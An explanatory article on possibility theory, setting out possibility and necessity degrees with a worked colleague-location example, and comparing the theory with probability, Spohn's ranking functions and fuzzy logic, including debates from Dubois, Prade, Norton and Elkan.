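# Possibility theory: ranking what is plausible when information is incomplete and rules have exceptions

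## Reasoning from incomplete information, and the two degrees of possibility theory

Possibility theory is a mathematical theory of uncertainty for incomplete information. It ranks the ways the world could be, from fully possible down to impossible, and derives from that ranking two degrees for every proposition: how possible it is and how certain it is. Probability theory gives each proposition one number, and the numbers for a proposition and its negation must sum to 1. Possibility theory in its basic form uses only the order of the states, not how much more plausible one is than another. The economist G. L. S. Shackle worked out the core of the idea from the 1940s on, the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh named the theory in the late 1970s, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, researchers at a computer science institute in Toulouse, have done much of the work on it since.

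### What plausible reasoning demands

Possibility theory addresses a problem that the builders of expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules to individual cases) ran into early. A program has to reach plausible conclusions about a particular case even though its general knowledge has exceptions and its information about the case is incomplete. A doctor faces the same problem when she knows what usually goes with which disease but has only a handful of test results for the patient in front of her. Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning*, describe the problem in these terms and set three requirements for any formalism meant to solve it.

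A formalism for reasoning from incomplete information must keep facts about the case separate from general knowledge. When a new test result comes in, the doctor's general knowledge of diseases stays the same, but the patient now belongs to a narrower class of patients. When she learns a new rule, her general knowledge changes. A formalism that stores facts and general knowledge in the same form cannot distinguish these two events.

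It must also represent ignorance without bias. A reasoner can be sure that a proposition is true, be sure that it is false, or not know. How ignorance is represented should not depend on the number of situations in which the proposition holds, because that number changes with how the situations are described. Someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather may list the options as "rain" and "dry", or as "rain", "snow" and "dry". Rain is one of two options in the first list and one of three in the second, though the person's knowledge is the same.

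Finally, it must allow the reasoner to withdraw conclusions. Plausible reasoning goes beyond what the evidence strictly entails by assuming that the case is as normal as the evidence allows. Further evidence may show that the case is less normal than it looked, and the reasoner must then give up the conclusion. Logicians call such inference nonmonotonic because learning more can overturn earlier conclusions.

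Classical logic does not keep facts separate from rules, and it cannot withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives. The standard example has three rules: penguins are birds, birds fly, and penguins do not fly. If these are written as ordinary logical implications, then from the fact that Tweety is a bird it follows that Tweety flies, as it should. But if Tweety is a penguin, it follows both that Tweety flies and that Tweety does not, and since anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, the rules become useless. Changing the second rule to "birds that are not penguins fly" removes the contradiction, but someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can no longer conclude that Tweety flies, because they cannot establish that Tweety is not a penguin. The list of exceptions also has no natural end, and each addition means reworking the rules.

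The problem lies in classical logic itself, not only in the choice of wording. Propositional logic represents both facts and rules as formulas, without distinguishing between them. First-order logic can distinguish a statement about Tweety from a statement about all birds, but "all" allows no exceptions, and "some" is too weak to express what normally happens. Classical logic is also monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of statements still follows when more are added, so new information can never lead it to withdraw a conclusion.

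Classical logic handles ignorance well. A set of statements K entails a proposition, entails its negation, or entails neither, and in the last case the proposition's truth is unknown. According to Dubois and Prade, a Bayesian network, which encodes a single probability distribution over the states, has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It separates facts from general knowledge and can retract conclusions, but it cannot express ignorance.

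Still, the logical treatment of ignorance is crude, because the reasoner cannot record that some of the propositions K leaves open are much closer to certain than others. The designers of MYCIN, an early medical expert system, used numerical "certainty factors" to make such distinctions, which Dubois and Prade judged a partly ad hoc solution. Possibility theory keeps the logician's threefold division and adds degrees to it.

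### From a ranking of states to two degrees

A *state* is one complete way the world could be, described in as much detail as the problem requires. Exactly one state is the actual one. A *proposition* is the set of states in which it is true, so "A or B" is the union of A and B, "A and B" is their intersection, and "not A" is the set of all states outside A.

An *ordered scale* is a set of levels of which any two are comparable, with 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom. A *possibility distribution* π assigns to each state s a level π(s) on the scale. If π(s) = 0, the reasoner rejects s as impossible. If π(s) = 1, the reasoner has no information against s, and several states can have level 1 at once. The distribution describes a person's state of knowledge, that is, which states they regard as normal and which as surprising. Distributions are assumed throughout to satisfy *normalisation*, which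 means that at least one state has level 1. If the list of states is complete, one of them is the actual world, so a distribution that puts every state below 1 is inconsistent. Dubois and Prade, in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, say that normalisation expresses the consistency of the information behind π.

The levels may be numbers between 0 and 1, but a short list of words ("fully possible", "fairly possible", "barely possible") works just as well. On the ordinal reading, any relabelling that preserves the order and keeps the top and bottom fixed leaves the theory's content unchanged. Besides comparing levels, the theory uses only one operation on them, which reverses the scale, so that the top level becomes the bottom, the second from the top becomes the second from the bottom, and so on. The reversed level of λ is usually written 1 − λ, even when the levels are words.

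From π come two degrees for every proposition A:

Π(A) = the highest level π(s) among the states s in A

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

Π(A) is the *possibility degree* of A. A proposition is as possible as the most possible way for it to be true. N(A) is the *necessity degree*, or certainty level, of A. A proposition is certain to the extent that its negation is impossible.

Suppose someone is looking for a colleague on a weekday afternoon and knows her habits. The colleague is normally in her office, less often in the library and still less often at home, and she could in principle be abroad. Let the possibility levels be 1 for the office, 0.7 for the library, 0.4 for home and 0.1 for abroad.

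The possibility degree of "she is in the library" is 0.7, the degree of the only state it contains. Its certainty degree is 1 minus the degree of the most possible state outside it. That state is the office, at 1, so N(library) = 1 − 1 = 0. For "she is in the office", the most possible state outside is the library, at 0.7, so N(office) = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. For "she is in the office or the library", the most possible state outside is home, at 0.4, so the certainty degree rises to 0.6.

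| Proposition | Possibility Π | Certainty N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| in the office | 1 | 0.3 |
| in the library | 0.7 | 0 |
| at home | 0.4 | 0 |
| at home or abroad | 0.4 | 0 |
| in the office or the library | 1 | 0.6 |
| not abroad | 1 | 0.9 |
| in one of the four places | 1 | 1 |

In the ordinal theory, the numbers only give an order. The example uses eight levels: 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. That N(office) is 0.3 means only that it is third from the bottom, because 0.7 is third from the top. The table does not imply that "office or library" is twice as certain as "office".

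Two rules govern how the degrees combine. The most possible state in "A or B" lies either in A or in B, so

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)).

Applying this to the negations and turning the scale over gives the rule for certainty:

N(A and B) = min(N(A), N(B)).

"She is not abroad" has certainty 0.9 and "she is not at home" has certainty 0.6. Their conjunction, "she is in the office or the library", has certainty 0.6, because a conjunction is exactly as certain as its least certain part, however many parts it has.

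The rules do not carry over to Π(A and B) or N(A or B). "In the office" has possibility 1 and "in the library" 0.7, but the possibility that she is in both at once is 0. In general, Π(A and B) can be anywhere from 0 to the smaller of the two degrees. Likewise, N(A or B) can exceed both N(A) and N(B). The certainty that she is in the office is 0.3 and that she is in the library is 0, but the certainty that she is in one or the other is 0.6. This makes sense, since one can be fairly sure that someone is in one of two places without being sure which.

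Normalisation requires some state to have level 1. That state lies either in A or outside A, so at least one of Π(A) and Π(not A) equals 1. It follows that at least one of N(A) and N(not A) equals 0, so nobody can be even slightly certain of both a proposition and its negation. It also follows that N(A) is above 0 only if Π(A) = 1, so a proposition must be fully possible before it is certain to any degree. As the case for a proposition improves, its possibility therefore rises from 0 to 1 while its certainty stays at 0, and its certainty starts to rise only after that.

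Dubois and Prade offer one interpretation of certainty levels as priorities for keeping beliefs. If a set of beliefs is inconsistent and dropping either q or r would restore consistency, holding q more certain than r means being ready to drop r rather than q. This interpretation requires only that certainty levels be ordered.

The levels assigned to the four places also determine the degrees of all sixteen propositions that one can form from those places, so a reasoner only has to rank the states. Comparative probability lacks this convenience, because on a finite set, ranking the single states by probability does not determine the order of the propositions.

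### Ignorance, partial and total

The logician's three attitudes are extreme cases of these degrees. Being sure that A is true means N(A) = 1, so every state outside A has level 0. Being sure that A is false means Π(A) = 0. Being ignorant about A means Π(A) = Π(not A) = 1, so A is true in one fully possible state and false in another, and N(A) = N(not A) = 0. A certainty of 0 therefore does not by itself mean disbelief. In the example, the library and "abroad" both have certainty 0, but the library still has possibility 0.7.

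If π takes only the values 0 and 1, it only separates the states that are still possible from those the reasoner has excluded. Then Π(A) = 1 exactly when A is consistent with the information, N(A) = 1 exactly when the information entails A, and the theory coincides with the classical treatment. Intermediate values add degrees of possibility and certainty between these extremes.

A reasoner can be ignorant about some propositions and not others. In the colleague example, the reasoner is not ignorant about anything, in the strict sense. Only the office has level 1, so every proposition that includes the office has a certainty of at least 0.3, and so does the negation of every other proposition. If the library were as normal a place for her as the office, both would have level 1. The reasoner would then be ignorant about "she is in the office", since it and its negation would both have possibility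 1. The reasoner would not be ignorant about "she is at home", because its possibility would still be 0.4 and its negation would have certainty 0.6.

Total ignorance is the distribution that gives level 1 to every state. Every proposition that is true in some states and false in others then has possibility 1 and certainty 0, and so does its negation, whether the proposition contains one state or nearly all of them. How finely the states are divided also stops mattering. If someone splits "at home" into "at home, working" and "at home, ill", both with level 1, no degree changes. The same holds in the original example with 0.4 for each half, because a maximum doesn't depend on how many states attain it. *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (2025) likewise represents ignorance about an unknown quantity by giving level 1 to every value it could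 take. At the other extreme, complete knowledge gives level 1 to one state and 0 to all the others.

### Assuming no more than the information says

People seldom specify a complete distribution. They say things such as "she is almost certainly not abroad", and many distributions are consistent with any one such statement, so choosing among them requires a principle.

One distribution is *at least as specific* as another if it gives no state a higher level than the other does. A more specific distribution excludes more, and so makes a stronger claim about the world. Under the *minimum specificity principle*, the reasoner gives every state the highest level that the available information allows, so a hypothesis stays possible unless there is reason to think it impossible. Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, describe this as a principle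 of least commitment, because any lower level would add an unsupported restriction.

Apply it to the statement "A is certain to degree α". The statement requires N(A) ≥ α. By the definition of N this means 1 − Π(not A) ≥ α, or Π(not A) ≤ 1 − α. Since Π(not A) is the highest level outside A, every state outside A can have a level of at most 1 − α, while the statement puts no limit on the states inside A. Raise each state as far as it will go, and the result is

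π(s) = 1 if s is in A, and π(s) = 1 − α if s is outside A.

If α = 1, the states outside A have level 0 and the statement is an ordinary fact, while if α = 0, every state has level 1 and the statement gives no information.

Several statements work together in the same way. Each one puts a ceiling on each state, and the highest level that respects all the ceilings is the lowest of them. The colleague's distribution, it turns out, is equivalent to three statements of this kind:

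| Statement and its certainty | office | library | home | abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| in the office, 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| in the office or the library, 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| not abroad, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| lowest level in the column | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

On a finite set of states, every normalised possibility distribution breaks down into a nested series of propositions, each with its own certainty level. A ranking of states and a list of more or less certain statements can therefore express the same information, which is why the theory is so closely related to logic.

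The principle is useful for information that rules things out, but not for information that only rules things in. For example, a reasoner who follows it learns nothing from being told that "home" is possible at least to degree 0.4, because total ignorance already satisfies that statement. For observed cases, such as a record of where the colleague has been on past afternoons, Dubois and Prade recommend the opposite choice, the most specific distribution that covers the data, which treats anything unobserved as impossible. The reasoner therefore has to judge which sort of information they have before applying the principle, because the formalism does not determine this.

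Minimum specificity also settles how to take in a new fact. Suppose the colleague's office turns out to be empty. The ranking of places sums up her habits, and the empty office gives no reason to revise it; it only narrows the states to consider to the library, home and abroad. Among these the library is the most possible, at 0.7, but after the news some state must have level 1 again. The ordinal theory starts from an analogue of the rule for conditional probability, with the minimum in place of the product:

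Π(A and B) = min(Π(B given A), Π(A)).

The equation often has many solutions for Π(B given A), and the principle selects the greatest. If Π(A and B) equals Π(A), the result is 1, and otherwise it is Π(A and B). Given that the office is empty, the possibility of the library rises to 1, while home stays at 0.4 and abroad at 0.1. The certainty of "She is in the library" rises from 0 to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. "She is in the office", which had certainty 0.3, is ruled out. The new fact overturns a conclusion without changing the general knowledge behind it, which is not possible in classical logic.

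Under this rule, evidence cannot raise a possibility degree gradually. Anything we learn that makes a proposition more possible makes it fully possible, as when the library went from 0.7 straight to 1. Dubois and Prade acknowledge this limitation in *Possibility Theory and Its Applications*. Gradual reinforcement requires treating the levels as genuine numbers and replacing the minimum with multiplication, so an order among the states is no longer enough.

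### Where the idea came from

The economist Shackle rejected both the use of probabilities as decision weights and the practice of adding up scores over mutually exclusive outcomes in his *Expectation in Economics* (1949), as Earl and Littleboy (2014) recount in *Potential Surprise and Choice*. He replaced them with the *degree of potential surprise*, which runs from zero, for what would not surprise the decision maker at all, to a maximum, for what the decision maker rejects absolutely. This is the possibility scale inverted. An event is as surprising as its least surprising realisation, which is the max rule in reverse, and at least one hypothesis must carry no surprise, which is normalisation. Derbyshire (2026) has since taken up the theory for risk analysis, where an assessment has to rest on what people know at the time. The philosopher L. J. Cohen developed a very similar theory from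 the law. His degrees of provability coincide with necessity degrees, and in his account a hypothesis and its negation cannot both be provable to any extent. The philosopher David Lewis was analysing counterfactuals. His *Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility* (1973) holds that "if it were that A, it would be that C" is true, roughly, when C holds in the A-worlds most similar to the actual one. He doubted that similarity between worlds can be measured numerically and worked with nested sets of worlds around the actual one. The resulting relation of comparative possibility obeys this axiom: if A is at least as possible as B, then "C or A" is at least as possible as "C or B", for any C. Dubois found the same axiom independently in the 1980s, and possibility measures are the only functions that represent such relations.

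The name and the distribution π came from the theory of fuzzy sets, to which things can belong to a degree. Zadeh (1978), in *Fuzzy sets as a basis for a theory of possibility*, considered what a hearer learns from "John is young". If 28 fits the word "young" to degree 0.7, then, given the sentence, the possibility that John is 28 is 0.7. He defined the possibility of a set of values as the highest possibility of any value in it, and pointed out that this measure, unlike probability, is not additive. His best-known example is how easily a man called Hans can eat a given number of eggs for breakfast. Possibility here means feasibility, as in "it is possible *to*", whereas Shackle meant what one's information leaves open, as in "it is possible *that*". The book *Possibility Theory*, which Dubois and Prade published in 1988, derives both possibility and necessity from one distribution, which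 need not come from the meaning of a word. In that form, the theory is a general account of partial belief.

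## How possibility degrees differ from probabilities and from degrees of truth

Possibility degrees, probabilities and degrees of truth are easy to confuse because each attaches a level between 0 and 1 to a sentence. The difference between possibility and probability is easier to see if we set the numbers aside and look at how a reasoner can compare propositions under each theory.

### Two axioms for comparing propositions

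Suppose a reasoner can say of two propositions only which is the likelier. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability, was among the first to state what such comparisons must satisfy if they are to behave like probabilities. Let A be a proposition that excludes both B and C. Then:

B is at least as probable as C exactly when "A or B" is at least as probable as "A or C".

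A contributes the same amount to both sides and so cannot change the order. Lewis's axiom for comparative possibility looks much the same:

If B is at least as possible as C, then "A or B" is at least as possible as "A or C", whatever A is.

Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2004) compare the axioms for ranking events by probability and by possibility in *Ordinal and Probabilistic Representations of Acceptance*. Under the probability axiom, if A excludes B and C, then B is at least as probable as C if and only if A ∪ B is at least as probable as A ∪ C. The possibility axiom allows any A, and the implication holds in only one direction. If B is at least as possible as C, then A ∪ B is at least as possible as A ∪ C.

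Without that condition, the axiom is false for probabilities. Suppose three states have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the first is more probable than the second. Adding the first state to both sides reverses the order, because the first side is still the first state alone, at 0.4, while the second becomes "the first or the second", at 0.7. With possibility degrees, the two sides are equal, because the first state is more possible than the second and so determines the degree of both sides.

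The implication holds in only one direction. The colleague from the earlier example is normally in her office (possibility 1), less often in the library (0.7), still less often at home (0.4) and hardly ever abroad (0.1). The library is more possible than home, yet "office or library" and "office or home" both have possibility 1. Adding the office to both sides removes the difference, whereas in probability theory adding an event disjoint from both sides always preserves it.

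A relation is a *qualitative possibility ordering* if it ranks all propositions, puts the tautology at the top and strictly above the contradiction, never ranks a proposition above one that it entails, and satisfies this axiom. Dubois proved in 1986 that every such ordering can be reproduced by a possibility measure, and that no other functions with values between 0 and 1 can reproduce one (stated in Dubois, Fariñas del Cerro and colleagues, 2013, *An ordinal view of independence with application to plausible reasoning*). Comparative probability has no equally simple theorem. Mathematicians have known since 1959 that some orderings satisfy de Finetti's axiom although no probability function reproduces them.

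Because of its axioms, possibility theory also needs two degrees where probability needs one. If B is at least as probable as C, then "not C" is at least as probable as "not B", so a single ordering covers both propositions and their negations. Possibility orderings lack this symmetry. It is more possible that she is in the library than at home, but "not in the library" and "not at home" are both fully possible, since both are true if she is in her office. They differ only in their certainty degrees, which are 0.3 for "not in the library" and 0.6 for "not at home". The certainty ordering obeys the possibility axiom with "and" in place of "or".

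What the reasoner gains from all this is that a ranking of the states settles every comparison. Compare the most and the least possible place taken together, "office or abroad", with the two in between, "library or home". Their possibility degrees are 1 and 0.7, and any other levels in the same order would give the same verdict. For probabilities the ranking of the states decides nothing here. Each of these distributions ranks the four places in the same order:

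| Office, library, home, abroad | Office or abroad | Library or home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The ranking would be enough if the reasoner also knew that each state was more probable than all the less probable states combined. Dubois and his co-authors call such a distribution big-stepped.

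The ranking settles so much partly because possibility theory makes few distinctions between propositions. Four places give sixteen propositions, which the possibility degree sorts into five levels. All eight propositions that include the office share the top level. The certainty degree separates some of those eight, and the two degrees together sort the sixteen propositions into eight groups. A probability distribution can give each of the sixteen a different value.

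### What a single probability distribution cannot express

Dubois and Prade base their main objection to Bayesian networks on ignorance. Their argument of 1994 is short enough to lay out in full:

1. The reasoner's information leaves exactly three states open and gives no reason to favour any of them.
2. A proposition is undecided if it is true in some open states and false in others, and all undecided propositions are equally unknown.
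3. If one probability distribution represents the reasoner's beliefs, equally unknown propositions must have equal probabilities.
4. The probabilities of the three states add up to 1.

There are six undecided propositions: the three single states and the three pairs. Suppose they all have the same probability. The single states then have 1/3 each, by premise 4, and each pair has 2/3, which contradicts the supposition. So no single distribution represents this reasoner. Possibility theory gives all three states level 1, and each of the six propositions then has possibility 1 and certainty 0. (With only two open states there is no conflict, since 1/2 for each will do. The trouble starts at three.)

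Premise 2 is the one a Bayesian will resist. "The first state or the second" is true whenever "the first state" is, and it can also be true in another way, which looks like a good reason to find it more likely. The defence of the premise is that ignorance should not depend on how someone divides up the possibilities.

Norton (2008), a philosopher of science, makes this point in *Ignorance and Indifference*. Bayesians usually represent ignorance with the principle of indifference, which says to believe outcomes equally when there are no grounds for preferring one to another. Norton takes an example from John Maynard Keynes, in which a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain and nobody knows which. The principle gives France a probability of 1/3, but if the options are described as France and the British Isles, it gives France 1/2.

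Norton then considers a case in which neither description has any claim to priority, so the conflict can't be settled by applying indifference to the finer list. A glass holds a mixture of wine and water, and all anyone knows is that the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water therefore also lies between 1/2 and 2. If probability is spread evenly over the ratio of water to wine, there is a 2/3 probability that this ratio exceeds 1, meaning that the glass holds more water than wine. If it is spread evenly over the ratio of wine to water, that probability is 1/3. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns each description into the other, so the problem gives no reason to prefer either one.

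A Bayesian could look for a distribution that treats both descriptions alike, such as one that makes the probability density of a ratio x proportional to 1/x. But Norton points out that arbitrarily many other distributions also treat both descriptions alike, and that the even spread does not.

Norton argues that the principle of indifference is close to a platitude, and that the paradoxes come from combining it with the assumption that a state of ignorance must be a probability distribution. Without that assumption, one state of complete ignorance remains, which gives the same degree to every proposition that is neither a tautology nor a contradiction, including the parts of any such proposition. Possibility theory represents total ignorance in the same way, giving every such proposition possibility 1 and certainty 0.

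Dubois and Prade (2013) make a related point in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, a reply to Peter Cheeseman, who defended the use of probability in artificial intelligence. Let *a* be "horse number 4 wins" and *b* be "a horse with an even number wins". Someone ignorant about both might try to express this by giving them the same probability, such as 1/2. Since *a* entails *b*, the probability that an even-numbered horse other than number 4 wins is the probability of *b* minus that of *a*, which is 0. Probabilities meant to express ignorance therefore imply certainty that horses 2 and 6 will lose.

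Bayesians reply that one should first find out how many horses are running, list the mutually exclusive outcomes and only then spread the probability over them. Dubois and Prade grant that this works for dice, whose faces anyone can count, but answer that the builder of an expert system often does not know all the alternatives and may have overlapping descriptions. Adding an entry for "everything else" completes the list, but it is hard to see why that entry should get the same share of the probability as each named alternative.

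A different Bayesian reply treats ignorance as a question about how to bet. Whatever a person knows, they must accept some odds, and coherent odds amount to a probability distribution. Dubois and Prade object that the odds leave out part of what the person knows. Someone who has never seen a certain coin and someone who has tossed it a million times, with as many heads as tails, may both bet at even odds. A few more tosses could change the first person's odds a great deal but would hardly change the second's. A Bayesian can express this difference with a further distribution over the coin's possible biases, which is flat for the first person and sharply peaked for the second. The 1994 paper acknowledges this option but questions whether people can put numbers on their uncertainty about probabilities.

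The coin is a better argument against single probabilities than for possibility theory, because the two-degree representation doesn't distinguish the untested coin from the tested one on the next toss either. Heads and tails are fully possible for both coins. Dubois and Prade illustrate this by plotting support for a proposition on one axis and support for its negation on the other, which gives a triangle with total ignorance at the corner where both are 0. Probabilities lie on the slanting side, where the two supports add up to 1, and the tested coin is at its midpoint. Possibility theory covers only the two axes, where at least one of the supports is 0. Representing both coins requires a more general theory, such as Glenn Shafer's belief functions, which spread a total weight of 1 over sets of states and cover the whole triangle.

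The three-state argument rules out representing ignorance with a single probability distribution, but not with a set of them. A reasoner who keeps every distribution compatible with what they know will find that each of the six undecided propositions can have any probability from 0 to 1. Dubois and Prade accept that this represents ignorance without bias, and possibility degrees, if read as numbers, can serve as upper bounds on the probabilities in such a set. The case for the ordinal theory therefore has to rest not only on how it represents ignorance but also on how little input it needs, since a ranking of states is easier to obtain than a set of distributions.

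### Why weak signs do not add up

A drawback of the ordinal scale is that small chances never add up to a serious one, however many there are. If a machine has a thousand parts, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing today, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. On the ordinal scale, each failure is barely possible, so "some part fails" is barely possible too, and the reasoner is as certain that the whole machine will run as that any given part will.

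The maximum is almost the only useful rule for finding the level of "A or B" when only the order of levels has meaning. If A and B exclude each other, and the level of "A or B" depends only on their levels, then on a continuous scale the rule must still hold after any relabelling that preserves the order. Such a relabelling can keep 0, 1 and the levels of A and B fixed while moving all the levels between them, so the level of "A or B" must be one of those four. It cannot be below the higher of the two, because "A or B" follows from each. It must therefore be either the higher level or the top of the scale, and a rule that made any two barely possible events fully possible together would be useless. A short scale of words does allow a rule such as "two barely possibles make a fairly possible", but this treats the steps of the scale as units, and an ordinal scale has no units.

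Evidence behaves the same way. The symposium *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1994), by Elkan, Berenji and colleagues, contains a dispute on this point. The computer scientist Charles Elkan imagined an expert system that defines a watermelon as a melon that is red inside and green outside. For a certain melon, the evidence that it is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. Taking the minimum gives 0.5 for "watermelon", which Elkan thought too low because the two signs support each other.

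Dubois, Prade and Philippe Smets correctly replied that "watermelon" is by definition a conjunction, and that a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. They added that there is something to combine only when two distinct arguments support the same conclusion, in which case possibility theory takes the higher of the two certainty levels. But that rule does not resolve Elkan's underlying complaint. If ten independent witnesses each make a claim certain to level 0.6, it stays at 0.6, whereas a probabilist would end up far more confident than after hearing one witness.

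Taking the maximum is the cautious choice when nobody knows whether the sources are independent. If ten newspapers have copied the same agency report, the maximum counts the report only once, while multiplying probabilities as if the newspapers were independent produces far too much confidence in it. If the sources are known to be independent, however, taking the maximum wastes information.

In their 2025 survey, Dubois and Prade describe some partial remedies. One refinement keeps a list of all the weak premises in a proof, instead of only the weakest level, and compares the lists much as a dictionary orders words. This ranks a proof with one weak premise above a proof with five equally weak ones. They also mention ways of merging information from several sources, using operations other than the maximum and minimum, in which agreement reinforces a conclusion.

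### Three rules for learning a new fact

Probability theory takes in a new fact by Bayes' rule, which sets the states the fact excludes to 0 and divides the probability of each remaining state by the total that remains. Possibility theory has two counterparts. The min-based rule raises the most possible remaining states to level 1 and leaves the others where they are. The product-based rule divides the level of every remaining state by the highest remaining level:

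Π(B given A) = Π(A and B) / Π(A).

Suppose again that the colleague's office turns out to be empty. The last two rows of the table use a probability distribution that ranks the four places in the same order.

| | Office | Library | Home | Abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility before | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| After, min-based | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| After, product-based | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
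| Probability before | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| After, Bayes' rule | 0 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

All three rules preserve the order of the remaining places. Bayes' rule and the product-based rule also preserve ratios. Under the product-based rule, for example, home is still four times as possible as abroad after the news. The min-based rule does not preserve ratios, but they have no meaning on an ordinal scale. Relabeling the library's level as 0.8 keeps the levels in the same order, so it should not affect the result on such a scale. The min-based result stays the same, but the product-based result changes to 0.5 for home and 0.125 for abroad because it depends on the number used as a label.

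The choice of rule affects how certain the reasoner is, but not which conclusions they reach. "She is in the library" has certainty 0.6 under the min-based rule and 0.43 under the product-based one. Under either rule, learning A makes C certain to some degree exactly when "A and C" is more possible than "A and not C", a comparison that uses only the original ranking.

Possibility theory differs more sharply from Bayes' rule when the news is unsurprising. If the reasoner learns only that the colleague is not abroad, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the office from 0.6 to 0.63, because the excluded state's probability is shared among the remaining states. In possibility theory the office, the library and home all keep their levels, and the certainty of "in the office" stays at 0.3 because the library is as possible as before. When the news is fully possible, it raises the certainty of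 a proposition only if it excludes all the most possible states in which that proposition is false.

The theories also differ when a reasoner learns or supposes something they had ruled out. Bayes' rule is undefined in this case because it would require dividing by a probability of 0. Under the min-based rule, as Dubois and colleagues note, everything becomes fully possible, so the reasoner is no longer certain of anything.

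### Spohn's ranking functions

In 1988 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed a theory very close to the product-based version of possibility theory. A *ranking function* κ gives each proposition a whole number, or infinity, as its degree of disbelief. Rank 0 means the person does not disbelieve the proposition, and higher ranks mean firmer disbelief. The rank of "A or B" is the lower of the two ranks, whereas its possibility is the higher of the two possibilities. At least one of A and "not A" has rank 0. A person believes A when "not A" has a rank above 0.

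Conditional ranks are found by subtraction: κ(B given A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A). If the office has rank 0, the library 1, home 2 and abroad 4, then learning that the office is empty moves the library to 0, home to 1 and abroad to 3. Dubois and Prade translate ranks into possibility degrees by setting Π(A) = *a* to the power −κ(A), for some number *a* greater than 1. With *a* = 2, the four places start at 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.0625, and after the news the last three have 1, 0.5 and 0.125, so subtracting ranks corresponds to dividing possibility degrees.

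So ranks have distances between them, which restores part of what the ordinal scale gives up. If two propositions are independent, the rank of their conjunction is the sum of their ranks. If ten independent witnesses agree, and the proposition that any given one is mistaken has rank 1, then the proposition that all ten are mistaken has rank 10, and the listener's belief is ten times as firm as it would be with one witness. Ranks don't change the result for the machine with a thousand parts. "Some part fails" still has the rank of a single failure, because the rule for "or" uses the rank of only one part's failure. Rank *n* can be read as a probability of the order of ε to the power *n*, where ε is a tiny number. A thousand chances of order ε add up to a thousand times ε, which is still of order ε.

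Spohn wanted the numbers because he wanted a theory of repeated belief change, which has to say how firmly a person holds each belief after every step. He defends them by arguing that how a person gives up beliefs one after another would fix the ranks, except for the choice of a unit. Dubois and Prade count the numbers as a disadvantage. In the 2025 survey they say that ranking functions have no logical side, because nothing in them corresponds to inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" at the lower of the two certainty levels. This seems too strong. If one measures belief in A by the rank of "not A", then belief in a conjunction is the lower of the beliefs in its parts, as with certainty degrees, and the inference goes through. The theories do differ in their conditioning rules, which raises the question of whether anyone can supply meaningful distances between levels.

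### An uncertain proposition is not a half-true one

Suppose a bottle is either full or empty. Someone who can't see it might give "the bottle is full" the value 0.5, but Dubois and Prade warn against concluding from this that the bottle is half full. The proposition is either true or false, and the 0.5 describes the person's uncertainty about it. De Finetti made the same distinction in 1936, when he wrote that ignorance about a proposition is a doubt between yes and no, not a third answer.

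Fuzzy logic deals with sentences that can be only partly true even when the facts are fully known. A man 1.75 metres tall may count as tall to degree 0.5. "A and B" takes the lower of the two degrees, "A or B" takes the higher, and "not A" takes 1 minus the degree of A. Fuzzy logic is therefore *truth-functional*, meaning that the degrees of a sentence's parts determine the degree of the whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, this property distinguishes it from probability theory.

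These rules fail when applied to uncertainty. Yianni Attikiouzel and Christopher deSilva, two other contributors to the 1994 symposium, imagined a passenger, John Doe, whose plane has crashed in a remote place. With no news of survivors, one might set "John Doe is alive" at 0.5. Then "John Doe is dead" also gets 0.5, and so does "John Doe is both dead and alive". They concluded that a program must reason with probabilities, citing a theorem of R. T. Cox that derives the probability calculus from a few assumptions. One of these is that the degree of a proposition fixes the degree of its negation. Possibility theory avoids the absurd result without that assumption. "Alive" and "dead" both have possibility 1, and "both dead and alive" has possibility 0 because it is true in no state.

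Elkan turned this difficulty into a theorem by adding to the three rules above the requirement that logically equivalent sentences have the same degree of truth. If "logically equivalent" has its classical meaning, every sentence must be wholly true or wholly false. "A and not A" is equivalent to a contradiction and so has degree 0, which means that the lower of t(A) and 1 − t(A) is 0. Elkan also showed that a single, less obvious equivalence is enough to rule out all but two truth values. Classically, "not (A and not B)" is equivalent to "B, or neither A nor B". Let A have degree 0.2 and B degree 0.4. Then "A and not B" has degree 0.2, so its negation has degree 0.8. "Neither A nor B" has degree 0.6, so "B, or neither A nor B" also has degree 0.6. The two degrees differ, and the same happens whenever A lies below B and B below one half. Applying the equivalence to the negations of A and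 B, and to A and B in the opposite order, covers the remaining cases. B must therefore have either the same degree as A or 1 minus that degree.

Dubois, Prade and Smets replied that no serious work on fuzzy logic had ever assumed this equivalence. It depends on the law that "B or not B" is always completely true, and fuzzy logic deliberately allows exceptions to that law, such as a man who is tall to degree 0.5. The published review of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (2001) also describes the collapse as an almost obvious effect of imposing classical equivalence on fuzzy connectives. The theorem therefore fails as an objection to fuzzy logic.

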